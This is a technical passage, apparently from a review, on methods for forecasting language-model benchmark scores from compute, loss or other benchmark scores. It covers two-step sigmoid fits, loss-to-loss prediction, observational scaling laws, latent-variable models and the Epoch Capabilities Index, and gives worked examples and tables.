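Contamination can also make a new developer's models beat a forecast. Zhang, Jin and colleagues' check on AIME 2025 compared its scores with those on another mathematics test, MATH-500. Developers could have trained on the questions in MATH-500 before releasing any of the models in the comparison, but the questions in AIME 2025 only became public on 6 February 2025. The team fitted

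log-odds of AIME score = α + β·(log-odds of MATH-500 score) + γ·(1 if released after that date, otherwise 0)

If newer models had learned the AIME questions, they should do better on AIME than expected from their MATH-500 scores, and γ should be positive. For 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores, γ was positive but not statistically significant. If there were no real difference, a shift at least this large would occur about 15% of the time.

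The lack of a significant result is weak evidence that AIME scores are not inflated by training on the test questions, since 90 models may be too few to detect a modest effect. The check estimates one average shift for all the newer models, so it could miss a single developer with inflated scores. It could also miss a developer that trained on both AIME and MATH-500 questions, because its scores on both would be inflated. A significant result would have been ambiguous, because newer models may have improved more on hard competition problems than on the easier ones in MATH-500.

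## Testing whether training loss predicts task performance in another setup

Curves that predict benchmark scores directly from compute don't explain large differences between developers. Some of these differences arise because one developer reaches a lower loss than another with the same compute. A prediction based on loss already accounts for that part, so it might transfer better to a new developer. This only works if models with the same loss get similar scores, even when different teams trained them in different ways.

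### Two steps and their errors

The two-step method fits one curve from compute to loss and another from loss to score. Marin's benchmark forecasts for Delphi worked this way. The first step is an ordinary scaling law. The second is usually an S-shaped curve:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor)/(1 + e^(s(L − m)))

L is the loss, m is the loss at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling, and s sets how steep the curve is.

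An invented test has four options per question, so the floor is 25%. If the ceiling is 100%, s is 10 and m is 2.25, a model with a loss of 2.25 scores 62.5%. If the first step forecasts a loss of 2.2275, which is 1% too low, then s(L − m) is −0.225 and the fraction 1/(1 + e^(−0.225)) is 0.556. The forecast score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.556 = 66.7%, which is 4.2 percentage points too high. The same error of 0.0225 changes the forecast much less on the flat parts of the curve. At a loss of 2.55, where the model scores 28.6%, it raises the forecast by only 0.8 points.

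The second step has errors of its own, and these can be larger. Suppose all the models used to fit the curve have losses of 2.5 or more. The two curves below would describe them about equally well:

| Loss | Curve A (s = 10, m = 2.25) | Curve B (s = 8, m = 2.1875) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 25.8% | 26.2% |
| 2.6 | 27.2% | 27.7% |
| 2.5 | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| 2.25 | 62.5% | 53.3% |
| 2.1 | 86.3% | 75.1% |

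On a test with 1,000 questions, a score near 27% has a standard error of 1.4 points from sampling alone, so the team can't tell from the small models which curve is right. At a loss of 2.25, the curves are 9 points apart. If A is correct but the team has fitted B, and the first step also forecasts a loss 1% too high, the team forecasts a score of 50.2% instead of the correct 62.5%. If the forecast loss is 1% too low, the two errors partly cancel and the forecast score is 56.6%.

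### Fitting the score to compute directly

A team can avoid the intermediate step by fitting the score to compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple with 130 training runs, using models of up to 17 billion parameters and 12 benchmarks. At a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted

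−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is the score after correction for guessing. With an illustrative α of 0.2, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by 0.63. A score of 5% then rises to 15%, 30%, 47%, 62% and 74%. The gains first grow and then shrink, so this formula also gives an S-shape, with only two values to fit.

The team fitted this law and three alternatives to runs with up to 6×10^21 FLOP, then used them to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

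| Method | Average error in score | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law | 1.5 points | 2.0% |
| Direct, power law with one bend | 2.0 points | 2.7% |
| Two-step, straight line from loss to score | 4.4 points | 6.7% |
| Two-step, S-shaped curve from loss to score | 4.7 points | 6.4% |

These averages probably leave out some of the harder benchmarks, because the power law's errors average 2.0 points and 4.7% across all 12. On GSM8K, the error was 5.6 points.

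Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-step method's larger errors to first-step errors that grow in the second step. They add that the two-step curves often matched the fitted runs better than the direct curves did. On average, however, the two-step fit was worse, with an R² of 0.974 for the S-shaped version compared with 0.986 for the direct power law. Part of the difference in error may therefore come from a poorly fitting second curve rather than from compounding errors.

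The direct method has limits too. It works only once scores are clearly above chance, so the Apple team fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. van Adrichem and colleagues' direct fit to the Delphi models' GSM8K scores failed for lack of such runs. The direct method's predictions are also tied to one setup, because A and α depend on how the developer trains its models. When the Apple team switched its training data to C4, a collection of filtered English web pages, the formula still fitted eight of the 12 benchmarks, but only with newly estimated values of A and α. The C4 models stayed at chance on code and mathematics. For predicting the next larger model in the same setup, the direct fit looks like the better choice. The two-step method is worth its extra error mainly if the second curve holds in other setups, because a new developer would then have to fit only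 the first.

### An accurate average over inaccurate tasks

The best-known success of the two-step method comes from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*. They trained 104 models on the text collections C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. The models ranged from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from 5 to 640 training tokens per parameter.

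For the first step, they used the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues with equal exponents for size and data. They fitted it to only five small models, four with 20 tokens per parameter and one with 320. That fifth model lets the fit separate the size term from the data term. For the second step, they used

average error rate = u − v·e^(−wL)

where u, v and w are fitted values and the error rate is the share of wrong answers, averaged over 17 tasks. They had started with 46 tasks and kept those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance.

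The loss forecasts were off by 0.7% for two models trained on RedPajama, one with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens and the other with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens. The 1.4-billion-parameter model used about 300 times as much compute as all five fitted models combined. Forecasts of the average error rate for the 6.9-billion-parameter models were off by 0.05% on RedPajama, 0.14% on C4 and 2.94% on RefinedWeb. The same forecast for the 1.4-billion-parameter model was off by 3.6%. The often-quoted 0.05% is the smallest of these four errors, which average 1.7%.

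The second step, predicting task score from loss, needed a much larger model than the first, predicting loss from compute. Gadre and colleagues added a model with 1.4 billion parameters to the five small ones, which raised the compute for the fit from 2.4×10^19 to 2.7×10^20 FLOP. Without that model, the error in the predicted score rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. The largest run in the fit then used about 280 times less compute than the target run, instead of 24 times less. The curve from compute to loss still extrapolated well over that larger gap.

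Forecasts for single tasks were far worse, even for the larger, 6.9-billion-parameter models. The forecast error rate on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, was off by 80% for the model trained on C4, 26% for RedPajama and 82% for RefinedWeb. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, it was off by 14% to 17%. Errors in opposite directions must largely have cancelled in the average. A forecast of one particular ability, such as writing exploits or answering biology questions, would not benefit from this cancellation.

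### How often a single task is predictable

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 of these tasks and sorted them by how the score changed with loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, they got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to classify.

They also showed that the relationship between loss and task performance can depend on the text used to measure loss. Models trained on C4 and on RedPajama fell on the same curve for HellaSwag when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on program code, the C4 models seemed to do much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code.

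These comparisons use the same models and scores and differ only in the horizontal axis. RedPajama contains program code, while C4's filters remove most code, so a C4 model has a high loss on code however well it handles English. The reversal affects which dataset looks better at equal loss, not which one gives a better model for the same compute. But a developer who used a RedPajama model's curve of score against code loss to predict a C4 model's scores would underestimate them on both tasks.

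The way a team runs a task can also change how scores vary with loss. Lourie and colleagues used 200 DataDecide checkpoints to compare ten tasks that also appear in Gadre and colleagues' data. Three of the tasks showed different trends in the two datasets. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' data, where the task offered fewer answer choices, but improved cleanly in DataDecide. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, DataDecide's models showed no trend, but their losses covered a narrow range. On MMLU, both trends were positive but differed in shape and noise.

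The 39% figure shouldn't be read as a general rate, because 95 of the 104 models behind it have at most 411 million parameters, and many of the 46 tasks are too hard for models that small. A task with no trend at this scale could become predictable once models start to solve it. The count also treats sudden jumps as failures, although an S-shaped curve can describe a jump once some models have reached the steep part. The counterexamples matter more than the percentage, because they show that researchers can't assume a given task will have a smooth trend, or that a trend found in one project will appear in another. In a 2026 study of small-scale experiments, the same group explains this in part by showing that laws for tasks inherit the tuning problems of laws for loss and make them worse.

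Some of the irregularity comes from how the questions are formatted. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested three formats for MMLU. It measured the highest accuracy any model reached and how much of the variation in loss on the correct answer was explained by compute.

| Format | Variation explained by compute | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Options shown, model gives a letter | 28% | 82.0% |
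| No options shown, model scores each answer's text | 68% | 57.7% |
| Options shown, model scores letter and text together | 61% | 81.3% |

With the third format, Held and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve from MMLU loss to MMLU accuracy using only their own models. They report that it also predicted the accuracy of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2. This is an encouraging result from one of the few tests of the second step on other developers' models. But the loss and the accuracy both come from the same answers to the same questions, so one would expect them to be closely related. A forecast for a new developer would still need that developer's own curve from compute to MMLU loss.

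The same project shows why that curve would differ. In models trained on the web collection DCLM with 10^18 FLOP, loss on humanities questions was 21% worse than on science and engineering questions. In models trained on CommonPile, which has more academic and legal text, it was 29% worse. At 10^20 FLOP, the gap was 12% with DCLM and less than 5% with CommonPile. Two models with the same average loss can therefore be good at different subjects.

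### Predicting one loss from another

Loss changes more smoothly than accuracy, so some researchers predict the loss on a task's correct answers instead of the score. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that one formula relates many pairs of losses:

L₁ = E₁ + K·(L₀ − E₀)^r

L₀ is the known loss, L₁ is the loss to predict, and E₀ and E₁ are their floors. K and r are fitted. The formula makes one reducible loss a power of the other. It can relate the losses of two models of the same size trained on different data, or one model's losses on two kinds of text.

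The team trained 88 models on each of six datasets, which ranged from web pages to pure program code. They then checked the curves on one 3.3-billion-parameter model per dataset, trained with 20 times as much compute as the largest runs used to fit the curves. When they compared training losses on different datasets, r stayed between 0.88 and 1.13, so the losses fell at similar rates. K varied more, and between SmolLM Corpus and the mathematical collection ProofPile 2 it was 0.55 in one direction and 1.72 in the other.

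From training loss to task loss, r was usually below 1, so each further drop in training loss lowered task loss by more than the last. From ordinary text to code, the returns diminished. Under that fit, even an infinitely large model trained on ordinary text would remain well short of what training on code could achieve.

The most useful finding for a second developer is that the method needs few new training runs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues started with a full scaling law for one dataset, then trained eight models on a new dataset and used them to translate the law. The translated law explained 98.6% to 99.1% of the variation among all 88 models on the new dataset, almost as much as a law fitted to all 88. A law fitted to the eight models alone explained between 45% and 97.5%. This mostly tests interpolation, because the 88 models cover the same range of compute as the original law.

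When the team predicted the 3.3-billion-parameter models' losses on tasks, the advantage was smaller:

| Task | From training loss on the old dataset | From compute, new runs only | Assuming no difference between datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 1.7% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.8% | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 6.4% | 5.9% | 11.5% |

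A 10% error in forecasting loss on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, is far too large when a steep second curve converts that loss into a score. In the invented example, a loss forecast 10% too low would lead to a predicted score of 93% when the actual score is 62.5%.

The formula also implies that the best model size for a given budget is the same for every dataset. That was roughly true of these six, but it conflicts with the finding from particle-jet models that the choice of dataset can shift the best split between model size and amount of data. All the runs used one architecture and one training recipe, so the study did not test other changes of setup.

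Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested those other changes in *LLMs on the Line*. They collected over 6,000 checkpoints, changed one part of the setup at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the old loss-to-loss curve. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokeniser or the architecture moved it little, and model size, text length, learning rate and schedule hardly moved it. The architectures included Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which updates an internal state as it processes the text instead of comparing tokens with each other.

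They measured the size of these effects by comparing models with about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. They averaged validation loss over five text collections and task loss over five benchmarks.

| Training data | Validation loss, Llama | Task loss, Llama | Validation loss, Mamba | Task loss, Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
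| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile, copyright-free part | 3.41 | 4.68 | 3.41 | 4.70 |

Two of the Llama models both have a validation loss of 3.58, but their task losses differ by 0.74 because one was trained on educational web pages (FineWeb-Edu) and the other on C4. The models trained on The Pile have the lowest validation losses but much higher task losses than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. Ranking models trained on different datasets by validation loss would therefore give the wrong order for task loss.

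Architecture has a much smaller effect than data, but the effect may not be zero. On FineWeb-Edu, Llama's task loss is 0.16 higher than Mamba's, although its validation loss is slightly lower. A smaller pair of models has a gap of 0.18 in the same direction. On ARC-Easy alone, the gap for the larger pair is 0.46. Differences of this size look minor on a plot that also shows the effect of data, but they could change a forecast score by many points.

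Mayilvahanan and colleagues also included some models published by another team, which matched their own in data and architecture but fell clearly off the curve. Unlike the study's own models, the published ones use the same matrix in their first and last layers. The researchers suggest this difference as the cause but didn't test it. The study covers no mixture-of-experts models, and most of the models trained for it are small.

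*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of expanding a training set and found that all runs, at all scales, fell on one curve from validation loss to task performance. This result probably differs from the finding about data because expanding a dataset changes its content much less than replacing it does. Developers usually build their own datasets and keep the details private, so applying one developer's prediction to another's models usually involves replacing the dataset.

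### Learning the curve from other training runs

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the S-shaped curve with a small neural network called NeuNeu. It takes a model's benchmark scores from the first 20% of a training run and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. The team trained NeuNeu on 144 DataDecide runs, then tested it on runs with a new seed, runs on a held-out dataset (C4), and models from outside DataDecide. The outside models were five sizes of Pythia, with up to 12 billion parameters, and OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which is only partly a transformer.

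The main baseline was an S-shaped curve that predicts score from loss, fitted separately for each task. The team gave it the true future loss, so any error comes from predicting the score. On Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid, its error was about four times as large as on runs that differed only in seed. This is direct evidence that a fitted curve from loss to score can fail in a new setup even when the true loss is known.

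NeuNeu's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped curve. Of these tasks, 57 are subjects within MMLU, so the table separates them from the other nine. Its averages are calculated from the published results for each task.

| Predictor | MMLU subjects | Other nine tasks | All 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task's average score in the training runs | 3.9 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
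| S-shaped curve, given the true loss | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Neural network, early scores only | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| NeuNeu | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

On the MMLU subjects, the S-shaped curve is hardly better than guessing the same score every time. NeuNeu keeps about 90% of its advantage over the curve when it is given only the new model's early scores and no losses, so most of the gain comes from those scores. The S-shaped curve did not use them, and a fairer baseline would shift it to match them. Another useful baseline would repeat the last observed score.

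Hu and colleagues also trained NeuNeu without 13 randomly chosen tasks and found that its error on them was no higher. But 13 tasks chosen at random from the 66 would include about 11 MMLU subjects, which closely resemble the subjects left in the training data. The test on new model families is more convincing, though Pythia is the only family in it from a developer not represented in the training data.

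NeuNeu's 80% intervals were close to accurate, containing 77.6% of the true scores. It picked the better of two training runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curve. It makes a prediction only after a fifth of the compute has been used, so it can help a team decide whether to continue a run but can't forecast a model's performance before training starts.

### A procedure for a new setup

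The team should first choose a validation set close to the task. The best choice is often the task's own questions, with loss measured only on the correct answers. If the team uses general text, it should avoid text that one developer trained on heavily and another filtered out, such as code, which C4 filters out. It should also fix the prompt format and the number of answer choices, because changing either can change the trend.

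As in Marin's Delphi forecasts, the first step should predict a smooth measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, instead of accuracy. If that measure is a loss, models with different tokenisers need a common unit, such as bits per byte:

bits per byte = loss per token/(bytes per token × ln 2)

A model with a loss of 2.25 nats per token and tokens averaging 4 bytes has a loss of 0.81 bits per byte. A second model with a loss of 2.6 nats per token and tokens averaging 5 bytes has a loss of 0.75 bits per byte, so it predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token.

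The team then fits both steps and tests them separately. It puts the new model's measured loss into the second curve to find that curve's error, then repeats the calculation with the forecast loss. In the example with curve B, the measured loss of 2.25 gives a predicted score of 53.3%, which is 9.2 points too low. Using the forecast loss lowers the prediction by another 3.1 points. Most of the error in this example comes from the second step, so more small runs to improve the loss forecast would help little. The team should also report a direct fit from compute to score and the task's average score as baselines.

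By default, a team should refit the second step for each new setup, using models whose scores are clearly above the floor. A team that wants to reuse an old curve has to show that it holds in the new setup. It can train several models there, spread along the steep part of the curve, and measure how far their losses and scores fall from the curve. Checkpoints from a single run help show the curve's shape, but they don't count as separate models because they share a seed and data order.

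The team sets the margin for this check from the error it can accept in the score. In the invented example, the score near the middle of curve A falls by 1.9 points for every 0.01 increase in loss, so a tolerance of 3 points allows the curve to shift by only 0.016 in loss. If the new models all lie off the curve by about the same amount of loss, the team can correct m and keep the rest. If the gap changes with loss, the team has to refit the whole curve.

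## Testing whether performance on some tasks predicts performance on others

A curve that predicts benchmark scores from loss often fails in a new setup, and outsiders can't use one for a model whose loss the developer keeps secret. Benchmark scores are easier to find, even for closed models, so a capability-transfer model can use scores on other tasks to predict performance on a new one. For this to work across developers, a few underlying abilities must account for most of the differences between models, and those abilities must affect the new task in the same way regardless of who trained the model.

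### From a table of scores to a few abilities

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Principal component analysis uses this overlap to summarise a table of scores. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then further sums that vary as much as possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) is the best-known use of this idea to predict task scores. The table below shows this calculation for five models and three benchmarks from the paper's data.

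| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | General ability | Programming ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 25.6% | 70.3% | 11.6% | −24.4 | −5.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.8% | 77.7% | 12.8% | −6.4 | −13.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.8% | 87.3% | 29.9% | 26.1 | −10.4 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 31.1% | 60.8% | 33.5% | −13.2 | 15.6 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 55.0% | 75.8% | 47.6% | 18.0 | 13.9 |

With each score measured in points above or below the benchmark's average, the two abilities are

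general = 0.82·MMLU + 0.34·HellaSwag + 0.46·HumanEval

programming = −0.28·MMLU − 0.46·HellaSwag + 0.84·HumanEval

General ability accounts for 70% of the variance in the table and programming ability for another 29%. The programming value is high for models that write code better than expected from their other scores, such as the two CodeLlama models, whose training included much more code.

The two abilities together almost reproduce the original scores. The average HumanEval score is 27.1%, so the estimate for CodeLlama 34B is 27.1 + 0.46 × 18.0 + 0.84 × 13.9, or about 47%, close to the actual 47.6%. General ability alone would give about 35%.

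Ruan and colleagues did this for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The main component, again a measure of general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variance, and three components explained about 97%, so the eight benchmarks overlap heavily. These figures don't show whether the abilities also predict performance on tasks outside these eight benchmarks.

### The observational method

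Ruan and colleagues' method has two parts. For each family f, an ability S rises with the logarithm of training compute C:

S = ν_f + θ_f·log C

Each family has its own starting level ν_f and its own slope θ_f, which describe how efficiently it turns compute into ability. For general ability, this line fits closely within each family, with an R² above 0.9. The other part is an S-shaped curve from the three abilities to the score on the target task:

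log-odds of score = α + β₁·S₁ + β₂·S₂ + β₃·S₃

These constants are the same for every family. Two models with the same abilities should therefore get the same score on the target task, even if one took ten times as much compute to train.

Because each ability is a weighted sum of scores, the prediction can be written directly in terms of the benchmarks. For two-digit multiplication, Ruan and colleagues published

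log-odds = 1.62·MMLU + 1.95·ARC + 0.55·HellaSwag − 0.63·Winogrande + 0.14·TruthfulQA + 6.80·XWinograd + 6.52·HumanEval − 8.00

where each score is between 0 and 1. The formula gives log-odds of 2.0 for Llama 2 70B, or a score of 88%, and −0.3 for Llama 2 7B, or 43%.

XWinograd, which has the largest weight, tests whether a model can work out what pronouns refer to in several languages. This has no obvious connection with multiplication, so the XWinograd score probably reflects some other difference between these models. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, its weight is 34.27. If a model's predicted subtraction score were 50%, scoring 3 points higher on XWinograd would raise the prediction to 74%, with everything else the same.

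Such a formula is reliable only while the benchmark scores remain correlated as they were in the original data. A developer that added a lot of multilingual text could raise the predicted subtraction score without improving the model's arithmetic. Even a small difference in the evaluation harness for one benchmark could have the same effect.

### Held-out tests on larger models

For most tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models trained with at most 8.4×10^22 FLOP, the compute used to train Llama 2 7B, and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. They chose tasks that other researchers had called emergent because performance seemed to jump with scale. The four main tasks were word unscrambling, questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value because too many models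 under the usual limit already had near-perfect scores.

The three abilities predicted all four tasks better than training compute or model size did. The team varied the test set from 60% to 5% of the data to check that this didn't depend on where they divided the models. The abilities had much lower overall error than compute in seven of eight such comparisons on emergent tasks. They were less accurate at predicting how well models convert English words to phonetic symbols, where the forecast missed the shape of the trend. The team suspects that the eight benchmarks don't cover that skill.

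The comparison with compute somewhat favors the ability-based forecast, which uses the held-out model's own scores on other benchmarks. The compute forecast uses one curve for all families and none of that model's scores. A harder baseline would be a forecast from the single benchmark most closely related to the target task. The models were also split by compute, so the fit included smaller models from the same families as many of the test models. A test that leaves out one developer at a time would exclude them.

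Curves fitted to a single model family did worse than curves fitted to many. Extrapolating from compute within one family usually required at least five models, and even then Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Meta's OPT each gave accurate forecasts on one task and failed on another. Using many families helps because it gives more points on the steep part of the curve. A team doesn't need to test every model, because a well-chosen set of 12 gave nearly the same curves for GSM8K as the full 47, though randomly chosen sets did much worse.

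Tests on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, are weaker evidence. Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models on two agent benchmarks (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard). They report accurately forecasting these models' performance from that of much weaker models. But when they held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the curve somewhat underestimated the stronger ones. On both benchmarks, HumanEval had the largest weight in the formula, so programming was the best single predictor of agent performance in that generation of models.

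### Twenty later models

The team published its formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them on new models after four months. By 1 September, it had collected 20 models from eight families, including Alibaba's Qwen2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 450 times the compute limit for models used in most of the fits.

The forecasts for the four emergent tasks matched the results well, including for Llama 3.1 405B. The arithmetic tasks were not a very demanding test for the strongest models, though. The multiplication formula already gives Llama 2 70B a score of 88%, so almost any rising curve would put a much stronger model close to 100%.

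The largest acknowledged misses were on GSM8K when the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The forecasts followed the general trend and were more accurate than forecasts based on compute, but they were visibly off. The fitted curve gives Llama 2 7B only about 6% on this version of the test, so the smaller models were probably too weak to show how steeply scores would rise, as in the direct fits to the Delphi models' GSM8K scores. Forecasts were closer when the models reasoned step by step.

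The preregistration fixed the formulas but not how large an error would count as failure, so readers have to decide that themselves. The test also covered new model families more than new developers. Of the six new families the paper names, only Jamba, from AI21 Labs, comes from a developer with no earlier model in the data.

Ruan and colleagues also forecast performance on three harder benchmarks, GPQA, MATH and BBH. Existing benchmark scores again predicted it better than compute did. The forecasts used new fits, so these were ordinary held-out tests, not preregistered ones. The team had also excluded IFEval and MUSR because no open model did well enough on them, and MMLU-Pro because it was too easy to predict from the existing scores.

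### Forecasting a model before anyone trains it

The observational method needs the target model's own scores, so it can't help a developer decide whether to train that model. *Sloth* removes this limitation by predicting each ability from the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

ability = α_f + β₁·log N + β₂·log D + β₃·log N·log D

Each family has its own starting level α_f, which absorbs differences in data quality and training methods. The β values are the same for all families, a stricter assumption than in the earlier method, which gave each family its own slope. The last term allows extra data to help large models more than small ones. A further set of weights turns the abilities into a score on each benchmark.

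The main advantage is having fewer values to estimate. With three abilities and 12 benchmarks, a new family adds three starting levels instead of 12. For the 53 families in the dataset, counting base and instruction-tuned versions separately, *Sloth* has 228 values to fit, compared with 672 for a law that predicts each benchmark from compute with a separate starting level for each family.

In the main test, the fit included only the smallest model from the held-out family and was used to predict the larger ones. The baselines ranged from a single compute curve for all families to a law that used N, D and a starting level for each family, but no shared abilities. *Sloth* often beat the compute-based baselines, but its errors were similar to or slightly lower than those of the law without shared abilities. Most of its accuracy therefore seems to come from using N and D separately and adjusting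 for the family. The shared abilities mainly reduce the number of fitted values needed for similar accuracy.

A version with one common starting level did about as well as the full version on some benchmarks. It is the only version that needs no scores from the new model family, so it matters most for a developer whose models nobody has tested.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to 285 models and 170 families in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They treated a family's starting levels as random draws from a normal distribution, which let them calculate a prediction interval for a new model's score. They repeatedly drew plausible values for the law's constants, then for the family's starting levels given the scores of its smaller models, and finally for the new model's score. The middle 95% of these simulated scores formed the interval.

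The team withheld larger models from families such as Llama 3, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 and predicted their scores on up to 12 benchmarks. Nearly all the prediction intervals contained the actual score. The intervals were much wider on GPQA and MUSR, where scores don't rise cleanly with model size. Most of the width came from the scatter of scores around the scaling law rather than from uncertainty about its constants, so adding more families would not narrow the intervals much.

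The ten test models the paper lists come from only six base families, so these results include few independent cases. Good coverage also doesn't prove that shared abilities improve the forecasts. The model still has to beat a simpler law with a separate starting level for each family on each benchmark, and *Sloth*'s small advantage over such a law suggests that this baseline is hard to beat.

The methods differ in what they need to know about a new family:

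| Method | Information needed | What it can forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Observational method | The target model's scores on standard benchmarks | Its score on another task |
| Skills law with family starting levels | N and D, scores of at least one related model | Benchmark scores before training |
| Skills law with a common starting level | N and D | Benchmark scores, ignoring family differences |
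| Latent-variable model | N and D, scores of smaller related models | Benchmark scores with intervals |

### Similar laws, opposite advice

A law can predict scores well and still misrepresent the abilities behind them. Both *Sloth* and the latent-variable model calculate the best split of a compute budget between model size and data for each ability. The table compares these splits for similar budgets, 5.8×10^21 and 4.0×10^21 FLOP.

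| Ability | Skills law (2024) | Latent-variable model (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or mathematics | 5.4 billion parameters, 0.18 trillion tokens | 0.07 billion parameters, 9.5 trillion tokens |
| Knowledge or common sense | 0.16 billion parameters, 6.0 trillion tokens | 4.5 billion parameters, 0.15 trillion tokens |

The recommendations are almost exactly reversed, although the two studies share several authors and much of their data. This is partly because the studies define the abilities differently. Many sets of abilities can give identical predicted scores, and researchers choose one that is easy to interpret. The reasoning ability in *Sloth* combines mathematics with logic puzzles and science questions, while Cai and colleagues separate mathematics from logic. But this doesn't explain the reversal for common sense, because both studies link that ability to HellaSwag, ARC and Winogrande.

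The form of the law makes its advice on splitting resources between model size (N) and data (D) extreme. Without the term that multiplies log N by log D, doubling model size while halving data always changes the ability by the same amount. If doing this once helps, repeating it also helps, so the best split is at the edge of the allowed range. In Cai and colleagues' fit for mathematics, that term's coefficient is 0.026 with a standard error of 0.024, too small to prevent this. A modest change in the estimated slopes can then move the best split from one end of the range to the other.

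As a check, the corrected Chinchilla law predicts a reducible loss of 0.94 for the model with 0.07 billion parameters and 0.36 for the one with 5.4 billion, even though the smaller model is trained on over 50 times as much text. A team should therefore use these ability laws to forecast scores for models similar to those in the fit, not to plan a training run.

### One number for every model

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, goes further and combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Few models have taken all the same tests, so such an index has to compare models indirectly. Item response theory, which educators use to compare students who took different exams, shows what this assumes. In its simplest form,

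log-odds of score = a·(c − d)

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

In an invented example with a = 1, an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0. Model Q scores 88% on it, so Q's capability is 2. Q scores only 12% on a new benchmark, so the new benchmark's difficulty is 4. Model R has taken only the new benchmark and scores 50%, so R's capability is also 4. The index now places Q and R on the same scale and predicts that R would score 98% on the old benchmark.

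The comparison depends entirely on Q. Suppose the new benchmark tests programming and Q is unusually weak at it, so that Q scores one log-odds unit below what its general capability predicts. The benchmark's true difficulty is then 3, and the index overrates R and every other model tested only on that benchmark by one unit. Testing several models from different developers on both benchmarks reduces this risk, because their strengths and weaknesses partly cancel. It also provides the data needed to estimate a.

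Evidence from the other methods suggests that one number leaves out real differences. Ruan and colleagues' forecasts were most reliable when they used three abilities. In Cai and colleagues' data, a measure of fit that penalises extra abilities improved sharply up to three and levelled off after four. A single index can still rank models well on average but be wrong about a specialised model or task.

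To test whether an index predicts scores on a new benchmark, a team should remove one benchmark from the index, recalculate every model's capability and predict the scores on the removed benchmark. Before any model has taken a benchmark, the index can predict only the order of the models, because the benchmark's difficulty and slope are unknown. A few models' scores are enough to estimate both and predict the rest. A suitable baseline is a prediction from scores on the existing benchmark that most resembles the new one.

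### When stronger models forecast worse

In *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026), Merrill, Lee and Karger tested how well ECI predicts the order of models on numerical forecasting tasks. They used about 30 models with ECI values from 114 to 155. They measured the agreement between ECI and forecast quality with a rank correlation, which is 1 if higher-ECI models always forecast better and −1 if they always forecast worse.

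One test used simulated games of FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game. The models read a report on the state of the game and predicted quantities such as a country's population or treasury. The correlation was 0.67 for the nearest forecast date and −0.42 for the most distant (95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02).

Accelerating growth that ends suddenly seems to cause the reversal. The correlation was −0.62 in simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until the authorities intervened, but 0.61 in a control with steady growth and the same kind of sudden fall. More capable models detected the exponential growth and extended it further, which raised the upper end of their forecasts far above the actual outcome.

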